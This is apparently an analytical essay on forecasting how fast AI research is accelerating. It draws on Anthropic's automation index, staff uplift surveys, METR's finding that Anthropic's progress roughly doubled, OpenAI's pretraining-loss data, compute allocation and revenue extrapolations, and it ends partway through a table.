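Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the code has little value. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so Claude did not save four years of work that the company would have done anyway.

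Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5x could be too low, because it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made researchers 1.3x as productive at everything else, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x. These figures cover all of a researcher's work, so the uplift for coding alone would be higher.

### Anthropic's chart of automation levels

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its research work Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI has no part in a task, to level 5, where it works fully autonomously. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) describes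 levels 3 and 4, the most important intermediate levels. At level 3, AI does a meaningful share of the task while people guide it closely. At level 4, a person gives a broad instruction and monitors the AI as it does most of the task.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4). More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that Claude led less than 1% in February. To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

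This method avoids asking people to imagine working without AI. But it relies on Claude to judge its own role, and the task list comes from a month when AI had already changed what people chose to work on. If staff had taken up many tasks because Claude could do them, the 26% would overstate how much of the older work Claude had taken over. The figure also depends on how much people are willing to delegate, since a company in a hurry might let AI lead work that a person would do better.

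Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the chart in November and estimated that a SAR would arrive in late 2027, without allowing for any further speedup from automation. By a rough calculation, if the share of work that Claude leads follows an S-shaped curve and rose from 1% in February to 26% in August, it will pass 90% around February 2027 and 99% around June. Even at 99%, people would still be setting the goals and monitoring the work. A SAR has to work without people doing either, and forecasters can't measure how fast level 5 is growing while its share is zero.

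Anthropic has also used its records to study whether Claude could choose research directions itself. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes before it is good enough to direct the research.

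### Extrapolating uplift to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's favourite simple method assumes that the gain above 1x doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20x. With Kokotajlo's values, it gave a date of May 2028. The table uses the same threshold, counts from August 2026, and varies the starting uplift and the doubling time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
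|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |

The first row is based on Anthropic's surveys, taken nearly at face value. The last row starts from the better of the two results in METR's second trial, a result METR considers too low. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these sources and Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7x uplift from AI for research staff as a whole. Kokotajlo also chose a doubling time longer than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think growth has been slower.

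The 3.5-month doubling time corrects for Mythos Preview being well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between the surveys for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months. That is a twelvefold increase, or 3.6 doublings, which gives an uncorrected doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project instead used the date on which a model that capable would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed on trend. A doubling time of 3.5 months implies a date around October 2026, about six months after Mythos Preview actually appeared.

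The correction makes sense if Mythos was a single jump, because the surveys then show how much uplift increases as models become more capable, and capability should keep growing at its old rate. If Mythos was instead the start of a lasting speedup, the correction puts AC too late. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical pace supports this second reading. The starting date is also uncertain, because staff reported the 4x in the spring, not in August. With the same 3.5-month doubling time, counting from April would put AC in January 2027, and counting from the corrected October date would put it in July 2027.

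Anthropic's code output offers a partial check on the doubling time. Kwa's simple formula converts the figures for the last three quarters into uplifts of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. Over the whole period, the gain above 1x doubled about every 3.6 months, close to the corrected survey figure. Most of the rise came in the quarter when staff first had Mythos Preview, and between the last two quarters the doubling time was about eight months. But the match with the survey depends on how wordy the code is. If half the lines in every quarter were padding, the same calculation would give a doubling time of two months.

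### How exaggeration changes the date

Suppose staff always exaggerate their gain by the same factor $k$, so that the reported value of $U-1$ is $k$ times the true one. The factor cancels out when a forecaster compares two surveys, so the doubling time is still right. Only the starting point is wrong. If the doubling time is $D$, the forecast is too early by

$$\Delta t = D \log_2 k$$

If staff report 4x when the truth is 2x, they report a gain of 3 instead of 1, so $k = 3$. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, correcting this error moves the AC date 5.5 months later, from May to November 2027.

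Exaggeration distorts the forecast more if it grows over time. Suppose the September 2025 answers were accurate, at 1.25x, but staff had begun to exaggerate by the time of the Mythos poll and reported 4x when the truth was 2x. The true gain then rose from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings instead of 3.6. With the same correction for Mythos, the doubling time is 6.3 months, and AC arrives in November 2028. Today's uplift is 2x in both examples, but the slower growth in this one delays AC by another year.

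The exaggeration is likely to grow as AI improves, even if engineers get no worse at estimating time. The engineer in the example has 20 hours of work that AI speeds up and 20 hours that it doesn't. If AI made the first kind ten times as fast instead of five, the old week's work would take 22 hours, and the true uplift on that work would rise only from 1.67x to 1.82x. But the engineer would now have 18 spare hours, and would fill them with tasks that would take 180 hours by hand. The engineer's survey answer would rise from 3x to 5.5x.

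Staff's exaggeration of AI's benefits has more likely grown than shrunk, because METR's surveys and transcripts suggest that low-value tasks now make up a substantial part of what people do with AI. That makes a doubling time of five months, or somewhat longer, easier to defend than one of 3.5 months. The exaggeration could still have shrunk. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI in September 2025 as badly as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true gain has grown faster than their answers suggest. Staff have also had more time to learn what AI is good at.

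Confusing headcount with speed can also shift the estimated date. In the discussion *Suppose uplift at the start of 2026 was 1.6x*, 1.6x means that AI is worth having 1.6 times as many software engineers. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, that is a speedup of only about 1.26x. Using 1.6x in the formula instead would make the estimated date for AC about six months too early, given a five-month doubling time. One participant in the discussion doubts that uplift can give much narrower forecasts than other methods, because current data on uplift are so poor.

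Even perfect measurements of uplift would not show whether its growth will continue. The AI Futures Project expects uplift to grow faster than exponentially as AC gets close, because AI will be doing nearly all the coding tasks. Halstead suggests that growth could slow instead, because engineers may still be needed to make up for AI's poor judgement or untrustworthiness, and those problems may improve more slowly than technical skill. In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported uplift at a steady exponential rate and got a SAR in mid-2028, but warned that the self-reports might be too high. METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly, which would let researchers compare the uplift people predicted with what they later report.

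## Measuring whether AI progress itself has sped up

AI can help a company's staff get much more done without better models arriving any sooner. Forecasters can test whether models are improving faster by comparing the company's current rate of improvement with the rate when AI was little help. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that the pace had doubled. This estimate is the most direct evidence so far that AI progress has accelerated.

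### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs, and figures on staffing and training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also interviewed roughly 15 employees. The researchers did not ask to try the unreleased models.

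Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team said a true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup, the part of the assessment that forecasters most need. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

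The main evidence still public is a chart of AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. In METR's main analysis, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

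The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption matters because the index has no natural unit. The larger the assumed step from a very hard task to a slightly harder one, the more points recent models have gained. The estimate also falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models.

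Including unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9x. METR dated each of these models by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put them on the same timeline as public models. The internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could reach that conclusion.

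METR listed reasons why its estimate might be too high. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration. The speedup may also be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In that case, it would help much less with choosing what to research, because nobody has a reliable grader for that.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding a single idea could once take up to two days, which put people off some experiments, and that they now try far more ideas.

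In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described early signs of this. If METR is right about the pace, the speed of AI progress can double well before a SAR arrives.

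### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

Whether the figure is above or below 2x matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the speedup plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

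Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that the speedup from AI was significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

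METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and said the public August report understated the overall acceleration. The August report estimated how much research had sped up short of full automation, but the February report, which METR (2026) had criticised, did not.

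By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. That seems right if one accepts METR's central judgement, but the policy sets a stricter comparison than METR's chart. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic had a slow stretch in that period, progress could be twice the average pace and still less than twice the fastest.

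### Other explanations for the jump

The break in Anthropic's trend first attracted attention in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to bring about six months of progress on AECI in only two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it may have been about five times as large.
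- AI was learning general skills for long tasks, so that progress on such tasks would become superexponential.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were making progress three times as fast.

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. The fourth required far more uplift than anyone had good evidence for. Todd put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6x, which would speed up AI progress only about 1.2x because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic itself estimated that progress would be less than twice as fast even if researchers were four times as productive. A reader objected to the third explanation, arguing that getting good at tasks lasting several weeks does not make junior programmers able to lead a project lasting several years.

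The autumn data suggest that the speedup was not a fluke, since newer internal models have stayed above the old trend. They also suggest that a one-off increase in training compute does not explain all of it, though it may explain some. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. If that is right, part of METR's 1.9x reflects a one-time jump by Anthropic, and the lasting acceleration is smaller. The chart has so few models that it is hard to tell whether this interpretation or METR's is correct.

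Another objection is that Anthropic's speedup might be a benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. The combined frontier of all companies' models sped up about twofold in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's own trend did not speed up then. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by a similar factor, about a year apart. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI helping with research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

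This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It may also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. METR claims that AI has since become the main reason progress remains fast, but the evidence for this is redacted. More data should help distinguish the two explanations. After OpenAI's break in 2024, progress continued at a roughly constant faster pace. If AI is driving Anthropic's acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, but if the cause is the late arrival of reinforcement learning, it should stay near 2x or fall back.

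### From faster researchers to faster progress

Todd's step from 1.6x labour to 1.2x progress needs a model of how research uses its inputs. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and R&D compute, the computing power that a company spends on experiments, runs the tests. A common formula comes from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

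Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is R&D compute. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of software progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of $4^{0.55}$, or 2.1.

Models improve through better software and because companies keep increasing training compute. If software supplied a share $s$ of earlier progress and training compute grows as before, making software progress $x$ times as fast makes overall progress $1+s(x-1)$ times as fast. The table uses shares of one half and two thirds.

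| Labour speedup | Software progress | Overall progress if $s=1/2$ | Overall progress if $s=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.3x | 2.7x |

The first row reproduces Todd's 1.2x, and the third is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity would not quite double progress. The second row uses Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, which is based on the company's code output in the second quarter of 2026. That uplift would account for well under half of a doubling in overall progress, so either it grew a great deal by October or something besides labour contributed.

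Forecasters can also run the calculation backwards. The AI Futures Project credits AI with an acceleration of 1.7x, which is about what METR's two numbers give. AECI's pace rose by 0.9 above its old level, and if AI caused 80% of that, its effect is

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

(Dividing the effect in proportion to logarithms gives $1.9^{0.8}$, also about 1.7.) Under Greenblatt's formula, making software progress 1.7 times as fast takes 2.6 times the labour. But AECI measures whole models, not software alone. If overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, which takes 3.7 to 4.9 times the labour.

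The exponents are rough guesses, and the formula assumes they stay fixed whatever the ratio of labour to compute. If labour is harder to substitute for compute than the formula assumes, each addition of labour helps less, and a given acceleration requires even more labour than the formula implies.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

All of these calculations hold R&D compute fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that no sensible company would keep it fixed. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company should buy more chips or move some from other uses. Under Greenblatt's formula, if every unit of compute costs the same, the best response to a $K$-fold rise in labour is a $K$-fold rise in R&D compute.

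If AI doubles research labour and Anthropic responds by doubling R&D compute, labour multiplies software progress by 1.46 and compute by 1.37, which together double it. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that when this split is applied to METR's 80%, AI's help accounts for 44% of the acceleration, R&D compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. With 44% in place of 80%, the AI Futures Project's calculation would give 1.4x instead of 1.7x.

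METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not R&D compute, which is a separate budget. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. METR also expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. Tadepalli infers from this that Anthropic can simply scale up that compute.

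Total spending is consistent with Tadepalli's argument but does not prove it. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But if R&D compute had been quadrupling every year all along, that growth could not explain a change in the pace of AI progress. The argument requires R&D compute to have grown faster than before, or to have taken a larger share of the total. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute, and a record going back to 2025 would show whether either happened.

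The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant cost. Anthropic has to outbid other buyers for chips, or take them away from customers and training runs. Tadepalli calculates that for AI to account for 80% of the joint effect of labour and compute, the cost of an additional unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute. Todd noted a 30% rise in rental prices over four months in early 2026, but that is well short of what METR's figure would require. Anthropic could also have been slow to reallocate its compute. That would explain the 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli thinks AI companies watch their compute far too closely for that.

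METR could reasonably reply that if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI also caused that part of the acceleration. Both percentages can be right because they measure different things. METR's is closer to how much slower progress would be without AI's help, while Tadepalli's is how much AI achieves when nobody adds compute. Forecasters who expect compute to become scarce need Tadepalli's version, because only labour would keep growing, and a tenfold gain in labour would speed up software progress 3.5-fold instead of tenfold. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on R&D compute would slow AI progress more than METR's figure suggests.

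### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published data that do not depend on any benchmark. The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

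In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the data give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

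Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have made the loss fall more slowly over time.

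The slope could have changed sevenfold without AI research going seven times as fast, because much of the contrast comes from how little the loss fell before 2026, and OpenAI's problems in those years may explain that. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The slope changed at about the same time. OpenAI could then have applied its backlog of human research and its unused compute in several larger runs within months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it definitely happened, and faults METR for leaving it out.

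The old slope also leaves out the biggest advance of its period, reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but also notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

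If the sharp fall in loss meant equally fast progress in what models can do, the capability indices should also have bent upwards, but they have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from a METR note of 5 December: models may differ in how much they gain from using additional output tokens to write longer answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its main research.

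Anthropic's capability index has started rising faster, and outsiders cannot see the training data that might explain why. OpenAI's pretraining progress has sped up, but the indices do not show a matching acceleration in capability. Catching up could explain much of either change. It is less plausible that both companies caught up on different things within a few months of each other with little help from AI, which both were using heavily, but two cases are limited evidence. Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as soon as 2027. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should instead begin to fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog.

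### Public records of discoveries

Companies choose what to disclose about themselves, so METR's two studies of public records are a useful check. METR published a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, in April 2026, and a study of discoveries by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in August.

A count of discoveries covers a wide range of work, but it gives minor and major results equal weight. It also lags behind actual progress, because people take time to confirm and publish what they find. The speedrun has a public record of each improvement and who or what contributed it, so researchers can compare the gains from agents with those from people.

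But the speedrun is unusually well suited to AI. Its experiments are small and scored exactly by time, so an agent can test many ideas with little compute. In Greenblatt's formula, R&D compute is hardly a constraint there, and extra labour should help more than it does with a large model. If agents contributed little even to the speedrun, that would be good evidence against a large acceleration at AI companies. A large contribution would be weaker evidence for one, because it might not carry over to research that needs thousands of chips. Both notes also predate the last few months of progress, which matters for an effect that METR thinks AI came to dominate only recently.

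### If the acceleration compounds

A faster pace of AI progress brings every milestone closer, even if the pace never increases again. Progress that would have taken two years at Anthropic's old pace takes one year at twice that pace. Forecasters who extrapolate from the 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons or the three-month doubling time for research taste have to avoid counting this speedup twice, because both figures come from 2026 data and already include whatever acceleration there was.

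Cotra considers what happens if the acceleration causes further acceleration, and first estimates the increase in labour it already implies. Training compute is not growing any faster, so software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because both the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Cotra then gives labour and R&D compute equal weight, with exponents of one half, so labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

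Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new improvement takes more work than the last. At the old pace, hiring and growing compute made up for this. The human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing share of the labour to keep progress at twice the old speed. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the uplift must be about 10x. Cotra notes how well this fits the 12x from Anthropic's Slack polls, but the match is probably a coincidence if staff exaggerate as much as earlier surveys suggest. Tadepalli's argument also weakens the estimate. If Anthropic raised R&D compute in proportion to labour, the squaring step disappears, and 2 to 3 times the labour would have been enough to start the acceleration.

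In this extrapolation, a better model speeds up the researchers, who produce the next model sooner, and that model speeds them up further. Cotra finds that a naive continuation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the strength of the feedback. Count progress in old years, where one old year is what Anthropic used to achieve in twelve months. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles with every $k$ old years of progress, it grows without limit after

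$$T = \frac{k}{2\ln 2}\ \text{years}$$

The table counts months from October 2026. In the last row, each doubling of the pace takes twice as much progress as the one before, to represent ideas getting harder to find.

| Progress needed to double the pace | Pace reaches 4x | Pace reaches 8x | Pace grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 old year each time | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 old years each time | 9 months | 13 months | 17 months |
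| 2 old years, then twice as much each time | 9 months | 17 months | Never |

Cotra's conclusion requires feedback closer to the first row. METR's figures fit the second row somewhat better, since Anthropic's pace roughly doubled during a year in which it made about two years of progress at the earlier pace. But a single doubling is almost no data, and if nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, AI did not cause that doubling and none of the rows applies.

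Compounding also requires R&D compute to keep up. METR found nothing that would obviously hold back further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Beyond a year, additional compute has to come from new data centres, which would not be built ten times as fast just because AI made researchers ten times as fast. The gains also have to carry over from well-specified tasks to deciding what to work on. Otherwise, people will keep making those decisions at human speed, and the decisions will take up a growing share of the time between models.

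A measured pace of 4x in the summer of 2027 would be strong evidence that the acceleration is compounding. But it would not show whether the acceleration was heading for the 17-month limit or for steady exponential growth, because the last two rows of the table agree for the first nine months.

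## Forecasting from AI company revenue

Outsiders can see how much customers pay Anthropic, but not most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's pace. Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game. A company can train a model on problems like those in a benchmark, and staff can misjudge how much time AI saves them, but it is much harder to get thousands of businesses to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Prices can differ from what the work is worth, but Todd thinks they are more likely to be too low than too high, because open-source models compete with paid ones.

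### Extrapolating revenue to the size of the economy

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project described the simplest way to get a date from revenue. The leading AI companies were then earning about $20 billion a year, and this was growing 4.1-fold annually. If $R_0$ is today's revenue, $R^*$ the threshold and $g$ the yearly growth factor, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln (R^*/R_0)}{\ln g}$$

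The threshold was $100 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold to reach it, which would take about six years and give a date around the end of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, and starting from that figure with the same growth rate gives mid-2031.

If AI companies' revenue reached $100 trillion, customers would be paying them for most of the work in the world, so this method estimates when something like TED-AI will arrive. An AC would presumably come earlier, but the method doesn't estimate how much earlier. The AI Futures Project trusted this method less than its own model, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. Kokotajlo nevertheless said in advance that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier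 dates, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) makes a similar calculation and finds that revenue tripling every year would match today's world economy in about six years. The paper uses this to show that either growth slows within six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy, and You and Bye don't consider continued tripling a reasonable forecast.

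Critics say this approach is circular. An AI company could probably earn $10 trillion a year only if its AI could do most kinds of work, so anyone who predicts that revenue has already assumed AGI. Defenders reply that past revenue growth is evidence of how fast AI is becoming more useful, and that AI could in principle do any job, so its market has no obvious limit. Such a large potential market is a good reason to expect growth to last longer than it does for most products, but not to expect any particular growth rate.

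### How fast revenue is growing

AI companies often report annualised revenue, which extrapolates a recent period to a full year. You and Bye give these figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combined:

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Annual growth rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
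| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |

Technology companies that earn more than $1 billion a year rarely double their revenue in a year. But part of the acceleration in the table comes from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which was larger. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, which means OpenAI's grew from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion, a 3.8-fold increase. If both had kept growing at those rates in 2026, their combined growth would have risen to 5.4-fold without either company speeding up.

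Anthropic's growth, however, sped up. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Todd calculated would multiply revenue 81-fold over a full year. In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would stay near its older trend of tenfold growth a year once it was larger than OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold.

The latest figures suggest that Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing. Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times what it had been a year earlier. But quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Over a year, growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold, while 47% would multiply it 4.7-fold. A single quarter is limited evidence, but 4.7-fold is much closer to OpenAI's old rate than to tenfold.

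OpenAI's figures are less certain. In August, You and Bye estimated that its annualised revenue had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how the market fell in October after a report that the figure was well below what people had believed. If annualised revenue had been $30 billion in August, for example, it would have grown 2.3-fold over the year. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment and OpenAI counts only its share, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

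### Linking revenue to capability

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project introduced a version that predicts revenue from capability instead of from the calendar. It uses the revenue of whichever AI developer earns the most, leaving out suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, and fits it to the ECI:

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(C-C_0)/15}$$

Here $C_0$ and $R_0$ are today's ECI score and revenue, and $C$ is a future score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI score. The forecaster extrapolates the index, converts it into revenue, and guesses the leading company's revenue when AC arrives. Forecast revenue grows more slowly if a shortage of data centres slows AI progress, and faster if AI speeds up research. Extrapolating revenue over time can't represent either effect.

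The index was gaining 15 points a year, so the fit implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and chose a median of five- to sevenfold a year for the current rate. At 15 index points a year, revenue would then rise tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. Fivefold looks reasonable, since the highest revenue of any developer rose by that much in about a year, from OpenAI's $13 billion in August 2025 to Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

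The fit is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. If every 15-point gain multiplied revenue by ten, doubling the pace from 15 to 30 points a year would raise annual revenue growth from tenfold to a hundredfold. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. The comparison is rough because METR used a different index and included models that customers couldn't buy yet, but the gap is large. Either revenue lags well behind capability or something else limits it.

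Forecasters have to guess the revenue at which AC will arrive. Kokotajlo's guess must have been roughly $500 billion to $800 billion a year. His revenue, uplift and time-horizon methods gave basically the same date, and his overall median was November 2027, when the leading company would be earning that much if its revenue grew five- to sevenfold a year from $65 billion. Other forecasters have suggested that AGI will arrive when the leading company earns between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate, it passed $100 billion around November 2026.

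### How the threshold and the growth rate change the date

The dates in this table are illustrations, not forecasts. They are calculated starting from mid-August 2026, the middle of the quarter in which Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year.

| Growth in revenue | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
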